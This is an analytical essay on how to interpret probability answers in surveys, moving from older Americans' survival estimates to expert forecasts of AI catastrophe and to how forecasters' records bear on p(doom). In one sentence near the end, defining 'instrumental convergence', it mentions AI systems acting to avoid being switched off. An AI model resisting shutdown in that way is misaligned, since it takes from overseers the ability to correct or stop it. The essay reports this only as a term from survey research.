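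Another difficulty is that the location of the peak depends on the scale. If we redraw the four people's beliefs on a log-odds scale instead of a percentage scale, each curve has a single peak, at 10%. On the log-odds scale, every beta distribution peaks at its mean, α / (α + β). So if people think in log-odds, all four would answer 10% and the heaps would disappear.

One possible reply is that people probably choose the whole percentage that seems most likely, because the HRS asks for percentages. Under that rule, C still answers 0%, but D does too, because far more of D's curve lies near 0% than near 50% or 100%. The rule still explains answers of 0% and 100%, but the rule for 50% is then a separate assumption about how people use the phrase "fifty-fifty".

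### Asking people for a range

A more direct approach is to ask people how precise their belief is. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) did this with 1,255 HRS respondents in 2016. They first asked for the percent chance of developing dementia, then whether the answer was exact or rounded. Those who said they had rounded could give a new number or a range, such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

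| First answer | Said it was exact | Rounded, then gave one number | Gave a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 34.8% | 14.3% | 46.5% |
| 0% | 73.3% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 27.9% | 23.6% | 47.6% |

Nearly half of the respondents had a range in mind, and the median range was 20 points wide. This supports the premise that many people are unsure which probability is right. But the study's other findings conflict with the modal response hypothesis, which implies that people who answer 0% or 50% tend to be among the least sure. People who answered 0% were much more likely than others to call their answer exact. Those who answered 50% gave ranges about as often as everyone else, and their ranges were no wider.

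Hudomiet and Willis had already responded to similar evidence from a smaller survey by pointing out that the word "exact" is ambiguous. C's most plausible value is 0%, so C could call the answer exact and still be unsure. Someone who says 50% because they have no idea might also find it hard to give a range. These replies are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute by asking people. The topic may also matter, since two thirds of those who answered 50% about survival did say they were "just unsure".

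The two studies also found different patterns across groups. Hudomiet and Willis estimated that older people and better-educated people had more precise beliefs, but Giustinelli and colleagues found that both groups were more likely to have a range in mind. Giustinelli and colleagues found no clear difference between men and women.

Many people who gave a range left their first answer outside it, which is a problem for any model that starts from that answer. Either they reconsidered when asked again, or the first number was never a good summary of what they believed.

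### Ambiguity and probability weighting

Other economists have explained the same survival answers without assuming that people report a mode. They focus on the finding that, on average, people in their fifties and sixties underestimate their chances of reaching the target age, while people over 75 overestimate theirs.

Ludwig and Zimper (2007), in *A Parsimonious Model of Subjective Life Expectancy*, attribute this to people's attitudes to *ambiguity*, meaning situations in which the probabilities themselves are unknown. In their model, a person's belief in surviving is

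belief = δλ + (1 − δ)π

where π is the person's ordinary estimate, δ is their lack of confidence in it, and λ is their optimism, all between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5, an estimate of 10% becomes a belief of 26%, and an estimate of 90% becomes 74%. Ludwig and Zimper assume that δ grows with age, so beliefs move towards λ and away from the falling actual chances. With only four parameters, the model closely follows the average answers at each age.

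The model describes one representative person, so it does not produce heaps of answers at particular values. If we let people differ, however, someone with no confidence at all (δ = 1) answers λ, which is 0% for a complete pessimist, 100% for a complete optimist and 50% for someone halfway between. A mixture of such people would produce the same three focal answers as the modal response hypothesis.

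Grevenbrock, Groneck and colleagues, in *Cognition, Optimism and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, use *probability weighting* instead. In many experiments, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A common formula for this, which the economist Drazen Prelec published in 1998, is

w(p) = exp(−b × (−ln p)^a)

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an actual probability of 1% feels like 12%, 10% feels like 22% and 90% feels like 72%. As a approaches zero, the curve flattens and the person gives the same answer to every question. If b is about 0.69, that answer is 50%.

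Grevenbrock and colleagues estimated this curve for different ages and found that it flattens as people get older. They also had measures of respondents' cognitive abilities and optimism that were separate from the survival question. This is an advantage over the modal model, where the evidence of uncertainty is the focal answers themselves. At 85, people overestimated their chances of survival by about 15 points, of which weaker cognition accounted for about 5 and a general tendency to flatten probabilities for about 7. However, the weighting formula never gives 0% for a possible event or 100% for one that is only likely, so it cannot explain the heaps of answers at 0% and 100% without some additional rounding.

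The explanations are compatible, and the others could account for some of the error left in the modal model, which still overestimates survival at 90 by 25 points. But they suggest different corrections. If the modal response hypothesis is right, an analyst should reinterpret the focal answers and adjust the others slightly according to how certain each respondent is. If probability weighting is right, almost every small probability is too high and the analyst should lower it.

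An experiment could help separate the modal and ambiguity accounts by asking people for both their chance of living to 80 and their chance of dying before then. Someone who reports modes gives two answers that add up to 100%, because the second curve is the mirror image of the first. Under Ludwig and Zimper's formula, the answers add up to 1 − δ(1 − 2λ), which is 76% for a pessimist with δ = 0.4 and λ = 0.2.

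### Does the distribution exist?

The modal response hypothesis assumes that people have a distribution over probabilities. Lillard and Willis make this assumption even for questions with little or no objective evidence. It is not obvious what such a distribution is about. A person can be unsure whether they will live to 80, but if a probability is only their own degree of belief, it is odd to say that they are also unsure what the right probability is.

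Lillard and Willis use an example of two urns to show when second-order uncertainty matters. The first urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The second contains 100 balls that are equally likely to be all red or all black. The chance of drawing one red ball is 50% from either urn. But if we draw twice, replacing the first ball, the chance of getting two reds is 25% from the first urn and 50% from the second. Uncertainty about an urn's contents affects the probabilities only when there is more than one draw. With a single draw, two people with the same mean estimate should make the same bets, however much the precision of their beliefs differs.

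Survival questions are somewhat like repeated draws, because the unknown probability can stand for the share of similar people who will reach 80. An event that can happen only once has no such share. Some philosophers and statisticians therefore describe uncertain beliefs as a range of probabilities, without assigning weights to the values in it. If a person's belief is just "between 10% and 30%", it has no mean or mode, so the model can't predict which number they will report.

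Uncertainty about a probability is sometimes uncertainty about a fact. *Precise or imprecise probabilities?* (Giustinelli 2022), the published version of the dementia study, also covers questions about long-term care, such as the chance of entering a nursing home. People gave ranges and rounded answers much less often when they were asked to suppose they knew whether they would develop dementia.

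A person might put their chance of developing dementia at 30%, and their chance of entering a nursing home at 10% without dementia and 70% with it. These beliefs define a second-order distribution with a weight of 70% on the 10% estimate and 30% on the 70% estimate, so its mode is 10% and its mean is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 70% = 28%. Asked only about nursing homes, this person might say 10%, 28% or 50%. An interviewer who asks for the three separate probabilities can calculate the 28% without knowing which answer the person would have given.

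## Can these models be applied to AI catastrophe surveys?

No published study appears to fit either the rounding method or the modal response model to answers about AI catastrophe, though the formulas allow it. Hudomiet and Willis present their account of how people turn a belief into an answer as suitable for any probability question in the HRS format. But a researcher who uses it has to specify how the mean and precision of beliefs vary between people. For longevity, Hudomiet and Willis could rely on demographers' knowledge of mortality, which has no equivalent for AI surveys.

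| | Longevity (HRS) | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities per person | 11 to 21 per interview, with new interviews every two years | ESPAI: two about catastrophe, but up to 21 or so on all topics. LEAP: at least six about catastrophe |
| What changes the actual risk from one answer to the next | Age, target age, smoking, health | Only the deadline and the assumed speed of AI progress |
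| Predictors of a person's belief | The same, plus education and parents' lifespans | Prior thought about the topic, region, gender, employer |
| Outcomes | Recorded deaths | None |

### Enough answers, but nothing like age

The rounding method needs many answers from each person, on any topic. Half of the ESPAI respondents gave 12 probabilities for AI reaching each of four milestones by three different dates. Most of them gave three more for machines outperforming humans at every task. The five long-run outcomes and the direct question about extinction bring their total to 21 percentages, as many as in a long HRS interview. The other half estimated years instead of probabilities for the milestones, so they gave only about six percentages. Researchers could therefore already work out reasonable rounding intervals for about half the sample.

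Two features of the survey data would make these intervals less reliable. The probabilities of the five outcomes have to add up to 100%, which favors round numbers even among people who don't usually round. Grace and colleagues also converted some written replies to single numbers, such as "<20" to 20. The right interval for that reply is 0–20%, not a narrow band around 20%, so an analyst would need the original replies.

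Other surveys collect even more answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in two severity scenarios, giving up to 48 ratings each. But the rounding method works only when people write in their own percentages, because a list of options fixes the rounding in advance.

The modal response model needs only one answer from each person, but it also needs a variable that changes the actual probability in a roughly known way, as age does for survival. All AI researchers face the same risk of an AI catastrophe. Having studied in Asia or thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines may predict what a researcher believes, but it doesn't change the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Economists could compare smoking's effect on people's beliefs with its effect on their deaths, but they can't make that comparison for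 any of the predictors in ESPAI.

The closest substitute for age is the deadline. The LEAP experts' medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 imply a risk of between 0.06% and 0.09% per year in each period, so a constant yearly risk would describe them fairly well. A model could assign each panelist a yearly risk and estimate how much it varies across the panel. But unlike the standard curve for human mortality, which comes from death records, this constant rate comes only from the forecasts. So if it fitted a panelist's answers badly, we couldn't tell whether the panelist was inconsistent or expected the danger to peak in a particular decade.

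### How sure are the respondents?

The modal model estimates how sure people are mainly from how often they answer 0%, 50% or 100%. This is a weak basis for interpreting small probabilities, because the same answer can stand for very different average beliefs. The table shows the mean belief behind three common answers at different levels of precision, *n*. The first column uses the median precision estimated for HRS respondents.

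| Answer | Mean belief if *n* = 7.2 | If *n* = 20 | If *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 17.5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 21.1% | 14.0% | 10.8% |

If AI researchers were as unsure as the typical HRS respondent, an answer of 5% would correspond to an average belief of 17.5%, and everyone with an average belief below about 14% would answer 0%. If they were much surer, an answer of 5% would correspond to an average belief of roughly 5%.

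We can't simply borrow the precision estimates from the HRS. They imply that about 19% of people have beliefs so vague that they would answer 50% whatever their mean, but in ESPAI 2023 only about one in ten respondents gave 25% or more to the "extremely bad" outcome. This is probably because people who have no idea write 50% when a question has two outcomes, but not when a form offers five. AI researchers could instead be much surer about the fate of humanity than older Americans are about their own survival, but that is hard to believe.

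The model can also explain differences between groups in ways that the data can't confirm. In ESPAI, the median was 5% among respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines and 9% among those who had thought about them a lot. The simplest explanation is that the second group considers catastrophe more likely. Under the modal model, both groups could also have a mean belief of 10% and differ only in how sure they are, with an *n* of 18 in the first group and 82 in the second. Both explanations fit the data equally well because each person gave only one answer.

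An analyst could use existing data to estimate how coarsely many respondents round, how far rounding could have shifted the mean, and which groups give the most focal answers. Estimates of how sure respondents are, or of the average belief behind answers of 0% and 50%, would come almost entirely from the model's assumptions.

### Heaps at 1%, 5% and 10%

Answers about AI catastrophe cluster at 1%, 5% and 10% as well as at the focal values. If people reported the value they found most plausible, we wouldn't expect 5% to be more common than 4% or 6%. Rounding explains these clusters but not the answers of 50% that mean "I have no idea", so a realistic model would have to include both rounding and this use of 50%.

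Hudomiet and Willis left room for this, pointing out that people could round the mode in different ways, as in Manski and Molinari's method. A combined model would have three steps:

1. Each person has a belief with a certain mean and precision.
2. The person finds the most plausible value, or settles on 50% if the belief is too vague to have a single peak.
3. The person rounds that value to a number they are comfortable using.

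The third step would need changes for AI surveys. Economists usually assume evenly spaced numbers, such as multiples of 5 or 10, but the gaps between 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% widen. Someone who uses only these numbers and 0% would round anything between 3% and 7.5% to 5% if they chose the nearest number by difference, or anything between 2.2% and 7.1% if they chose the nearest by ratio. Rounding by ratio doesn't work for 0%, because every positive number is infinitely many times larger than zero, so the model would need a separate rule for when a probability is small enough that the person writes 0%.

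A combined model would also be harder to estimate, because several different beliefs lead to the same answer. Consider three people who use only multiples of 5:

| Mean belief | *n* | Most plausible value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12 | 2% | 0% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0% |

The first person writes 0% because they are unsure, the second partly because they are unsure and partly because they round, and the third because they are confident that the risk is small. Their other answers might show that all three use multiples of 5, but not which of these beliefs each holds.

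### What does 0% mean?

Hudomiet and Willis argue that we shouldn't take a reported 0% chance of surviving to 80 literally unless the person is terminally ill, because few people can be certain they will die before then. This argument is weaker for AI. A researcher may think the whole idea of AI wiping out humanity is confused, and literally mean 0%.

Others probably round tiny fractions of a percent down to 0%, whereas XPT participants often wrote them out. A third group may write 0% because they are unsure, as some HRS respondents seem to do. But AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so it would be risky to assume the same of them.

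On ESPAI's five-outcome question, Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave a probability above zero to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes, so 36% gave 0% to at least one of them. A respondent who gave 0% to both may expect AI to have moderate effects, or may just be keeping the form simple, while one who gave 0% to "extremely bad" and 70% to "extremely good" looks more like a confident optimist. The individual answers would show how many respondents fall into each group.

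Follow-up questions would distinguish the three meanings more directly. The table shows how people would probably answer each one, depending on what they meant by 0%.

| Meaning of 0% | Which range of probabilities seems reasonable to you? | What is the chance, as "1 in X"? | What if AI matches the best humans by 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no idea" | A wide range, such as 0–30% | Any number, or a refusal | Could rise a lot |
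| "Too small to write down" | A very narrow range, such as 0–0.1% | A large number, such as 1 in 100,000 | Rises, but may still be below 1% |
| "Impossible" | Only 0% | No number is large enough | Stays at 0% |

The first question is probably the most useful, because it separates ignorance from the other two meanings without suggesting that the risk is large or small. More simply, surveys could offer "just unsure" as a reply, as HRS interviewers do after an answer of 50%.

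The Forecasting Research Institute already has answers like those in the last column, from LEAP's questions about slow and rapid progress. Panelists who wrote 0% for every date in both cases are the most likely to be firm disbelievers, although some may have been rounding down each time. Those who moved from 0% to 5% or more did not mean "impossible" by their 0%.

Some zeros may be mistakes. LEAP panelists can misunderstand a question, even though the experts among them receive about $167 per survey. Murphy and colleagues excluded a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it. Asking respondents to explain the question in their own words would catch errors that no model of rounding or uncertainty can correct.

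### Two answers from the same researcher

Nearly every ESPAI respondent gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes and another in answer to one of the three direct questions. The correlation between the two probabilities would be the best available evidence of how reliable the answers are.

If the random fluctuations in the two answers are unrelated, then

*r* = *c* × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the answers, *c* is the correlation between the stable opinions on the two questions, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities. Since *c* is at most 1, the typical reliability must be at least *r*. For example, if *r* is 0.6 and the two questions tap exactly the same opinion, the typical reliability is 0.6. If the opinions correlate at only 0.8, because some people see extremely bad outcomes that fall short of extinction or disempowerment, the typical reliability is 0.6/0.8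 = 0.75.

The weak point is the assumption that the fluctuations in the two answers are unrelated. The questions were about 15 minutes apart, so people may have remembered writing 5% and repeated it to be consistent. A passing mood could also have affected both answers. Either would raise the correlation and make the answers look more stable than they would be over a few months. A low correlation would therefore be more informative than a high one, because it would show that people's answers either fluctuate or depend heavily on which question they get.

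Grace and colleagues don't report this correlation in their main results, and neither does AI Impacts in its FAQ, but anyone can calculate it from the anonymised answers. The most common direct question alone provides about 1,300 pairs, enough to estimate a correlation of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.02. It would also be sensible to correlate the ranks of the answers, because a few answers near 100% can strongly affect an ordinary correlation.

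The pairs could also help show what people mean by 50%. Someone who believes that extinction or disempowerment is as likely as not should also have put about 50% on "extremely bad" outcomes. Someone with no idea might have put about 20% on each of the five outcomes. If most people who answered 50% to the direct question put about 20% on "extremely bad" outcomes, that would support the claim that 50% often expresses ignorance. Similarly, anyone who wrote 0% for "extremely bad" outcomes and then 5% for extinction probably didn't mean that such outcomes were impossible.

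The Forecasting Research Institute could measure reliability over a longer period by repeating its 2026 catastrophe question, as it did with its question about AI's overall impact on society.

### How LEAP divides the variation

LEAP has published a figure that seems to answer a closely related question. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts to individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters.

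On many questions, LEAP asks for three numbers instead of one. For the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, each expert gave a middle estimate, a low value with a 25% chance that the true share would be below it, and a high value with a 25% chance that it would be above. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each expert's three numbers and combined these distributions into one. They then split its variance using a standard formula, the law of total variance:

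total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

If three experts' distributions have means of 10%, 20% and 30% and standard deviations of 5, 8 and 10 points, the average of their variances is (25 + 64 + 100)/3 = 63. The variance of their means is about 67. Uncertainty within individuals therefore accounts for 63/130, or 49%, of the total variance.

The actual proportion of the spread that comes from uncertainty within individuals varies by question. For work hours, it was 65% for 2025 and 53% for 2030, while the overall standard deviation grew from 5.7 to 22 points. For the share of new drug sales that will come from drugs discovered with AI, the proportion was 41% for 2030 and 48% for 2040.

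These figures also depend on the shape of the fitted distributions. An expert's three numbers don't show how the probability is spread below the low value or above the high one, and extreme values strongly affect the variance. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this and publish simpler measures of spread that don't require a fitted distribution.

The 49% reflects how uncertain individual experts are, not how much of the variation is noise. An expert who gives the same wide range every time is very uncertain but perfectly reliable. Noise would mostly appear in the rest of the variation, because if experts' middle estimates vary randomly from one survey to the next, the formula counts the resulting differences between experts as disagreement.

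The figure also doesn't apply to catastrophe, because it covers only the questions in LEAP's first three waves that let forecasters express their uncertainty, and none of those was about catastrophe. For an event that either happens or doesn't, people usually give a single probability, *p*, and the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*). We can still use the formula with these probabilities. The answers to the most common direct question in ESPAI had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points, so the total variance is 0.162 × 0.838 = 0.136. The variance between respondents is 0.23² = 0.053, or 39% of the total, and the remaining 61% counts as uncertainty within individuals.

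But this 61% doesn't measure how sure people are of their probabilities. Someone who answers 5% adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the sum of individual variances, whether they have studied AI risk for ten years or only just started thinking about it. To measure this second-order uncertainty, LEAP would have to ask for a low, middle and high value for the probability of catastrophe itself.

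## Do the answers track anything outside the survey?

Even with a perfect model of rounding and uncertainty, we would learn only what respondents believe, and we have no past AI catastrophes to check those beliefs against. Some critics conclude that the numbers are worthless. Others think we can still learn something from how well the same people forecast events whose outcomes can be checked, and from how much they agree with one another.

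### Is there any basis for a number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that all three are missing for AI catastrophe.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows how likely we are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

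A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can give a defensible probability that one will. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Some forecasters try to estimate when AI will match humans from the amount of computation in a human brain, but their assumptions are much less certain, and the result doesn't show whether anyone could control such an AI.

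The estimates rest on judgement, which differs widely between forecasters. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while about three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found mostly speculation about what a superintelligent AI might do, with no quantitative models behind it.

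### Could a track record show whom to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether a good record on other questions makes a forecaster trustworthy on AI catastrophe. Two forecasters, F and G, forecast events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1%.

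G's expected Brier score is worse than F's by (0.01 − *p*)² when *p* is below 1%, and the same otherwise. The average difference over all events is therefore

0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters, one of whom overestimates rare risks. Luck makes individual Brier scores vary by about 0.3, a million times the difference between the two forecasters' average scores. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with a logarithmic score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

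This conclusion is too strong. The trillion figure assumes that F and G forecast different events, which makes most of the difference between their scores luck. If both answer the same questions, their scores can differ only when *p* is below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every true probability is below 1%. A simpler test is to count how many of the events happen. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and is right, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If none happened, that would be fair evidence that G's numbers are too high.

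Finding questions similar enough to AI catastrophe is harder. The 300 events might be earthquakes, coups and epidemics, and someone well calibrated on those could still be badly wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that an excellent record of predicting elections would not make anyone believe the same person's forecast that aliens are about to land.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) signals commitment. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI development. That is a view about political legitimacy, and it doesn't make the estimates more likely to be too high than too low.

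### What a rough guess can still do

Defenders of forecasting point out that governments already have to judge risks with hardly any precedents. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet leaders still have to judge whether a conflict might become nuclear. Forecasters can also do well on events that commentators find hard to predict. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. But this is one success, chosen with hindsight, and invasions have many precedents, unlike human extinction.

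Another argument for numbers is that they commit people to other numbers. Let C be a catastrophe and E a possible warning, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid. The laws of probability require that

P(C given E) ≤ P(C) / P(E)

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million and that of the cyberattack at 1% can therefore raise their catastrophe estimate to at most one in 10,000 if the attack happens. If they then think catastrophe is much more likely than that, at least one of their original numbers was wrong. This tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent, not whether they are true.

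AI Impacts makes the more modest claim that even if its survey answers are only rough guesses, they rule out a consensus among AI researchers that there is no risk. This is hard to dispute, because nearly half of the respondents to the most common direct question answered 10% or more. If most structural engineers refused to call a bridge safe, the city would have reason to inspect it, even if none of them could calculate the probability of collapse.

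The argument is evidence about the profession, though, and only indirectly about the danger. It doesn't support an estimate of 5% over 0.5% or 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report combined numbers, but they want policies that make sense across a range of possible risks. A government could accept both positions by treating the surveys as a reason to investigate and giving the exact median no weight.

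### How XPT participants did on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because a person's success at predicting some milestones is evidence about their skill at predicting others. The XPT included such questions, and by mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned in 2022 to the AI results that later occurred.

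| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, since one unexpected improvement in language models could raise all of them. If they were independent, together they would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

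The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the experts may expect technology in their own field to advance quickly, which proved more accurate for AI than for climate.

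Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses these estimates at all should prefer those of the superforecasters. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, though the second can't be applied to AI catastrophe because there is no trend to extend.

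### Did the better forecasters see more risk?

The Institute found that correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had given consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, we would have some reason to move towards their view.

The test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If the true correlation were 0.3 and the reliability of the accuracy score were 0.25, the observed correlation would average 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 participants the standard error is about 0.08, so the test would find a statistically significant correlation only about half the time. Noise in the risk estimates would make a significant result even less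 likely. The result does rule out a strong link, so these data cannot identify a group of proven forecasters whose risk estimates deserve special trust.

More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### A Millennium Prize problem, years early

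LEAP provides a more recent test. In August and September 2025, it asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of them answered 30% or less and a quarter answered 81% or more.

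AI needed about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working together had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours, building on work by two mathematicians in Madrid, and that another model then put it into a form that a computer could check. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

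AI met the 2040 milestone, in substance, 14 years early. A forecast of 90% would have been better than 60%, but even 30% would be defensible, because events with a 30% chance often happen. The forecasts for earlier deadlines are more revealing, since the median expert gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027 and it happened twice in 2026.

The formal outcome is less clear, because the question depends on a report from the Clay Institute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that the Clay Institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after a solution is published. On that reading, the question can't resolve positively before late 2028. Mayland answered 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Many panelists with low forecasts mentioned the same rule, but a median of 10% for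 2027 suggests that many others were forecasting when the problem would be solved, not when the question could resolve. The 2027 median is therefore low partly because some panelists read the rules correctly and partly because others underestimated AI.

Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers at all three dates, and so did computer scientists and economists. Those with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. That problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes, which a different company solved.

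Forecasters don't always underestimate AI this badly. The median forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were only slightly too low for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved). They were 12.6 points too low for a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low for Cybench. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a new model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours at the start, which suggests that these forecasts were too low as well.

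### Why capability forecasts say little about catastrophe

An engineer in 1950 who correctly predicted how fast airliners would fly would not thereby know how often they would crash. The same applies to AI. Let A be the development of AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and C the catastrophe itself. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A)

Benchmarks and mathematical proofs are evidence mainly about P(A). Most of the disagreement about risk could be about P(C given A), which depends on whether powerful AI would have harmful aims, whether people could control it, and how governments and companies would respond.

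Suppose a sceptic puts P(A) at 30% and P(C given A) at 0.4%, for a total risk of 0.12%. If the Riemann proof then convinces the sceptic that powerful AI is certain, their estimate rises to 0.4%, still a fiftieth of the 20% a worried colleague might give. Further progress in mathematics could not close the gap, because the sceptic's P(A) is already 100%.

Capability forecasts can affect risk estimates. LEAP's experts gave median risks of 2% under slow AI progress and 10% under rapid progress. For someone with those estimates, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% increases the total risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. Since forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, some of them probably should raise their risk estimates for this reason. But this assumes that 2% and 10% are reasonable, and no benchmark has tested them.

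### Groups that stay apart

If evidence about AI risk were strong, we would expect people who study it together to reach more similar estimates. In the XPT, few participants changed their minds over months of debate.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive *adversarial collaboration*, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The "concerned" participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences in worldview, which a few years of AI news may not resolve.

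The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how far apart the two professions are. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 167, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 13 or more. Both are wrong by about 13 if the actual risk is about 1.5%. The same calculation for the XPT medians of 3% and 0.38% gives a minimum error of a factor of about 2.8.

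In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start with the same assumptions cannot knowingly continue to disagree about a probability. Forecasters are not ideally rational, and even months of discussion can't convey everything a person knows. But if people have shared their main evidence and still disagree this much, their estimates probably depend heavily on what they believed before they considered AI.

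People who work on AI safety tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. In February 2026, AI safety leaders gave a median of 25%. They may know more about the danger, or they may have chosen the work because they already feared it.

### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Field asked how well they knew terms from AI safety research and how far they agreed with statements about the risks, but did not ask for probabilities. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or didn't know what it meant.

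The respondents least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't know it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

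The relationship is weak, however. The correlation between familiarity with "instrumental convergence" and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, could have produced this correlation on their own. They disagreed with the statement more than others did, by about 1.4 standard deviations. If they also scored two standard deviations higher on familiarity, which is plausible for people who work in the field, the correlation would be roughly −0.23 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

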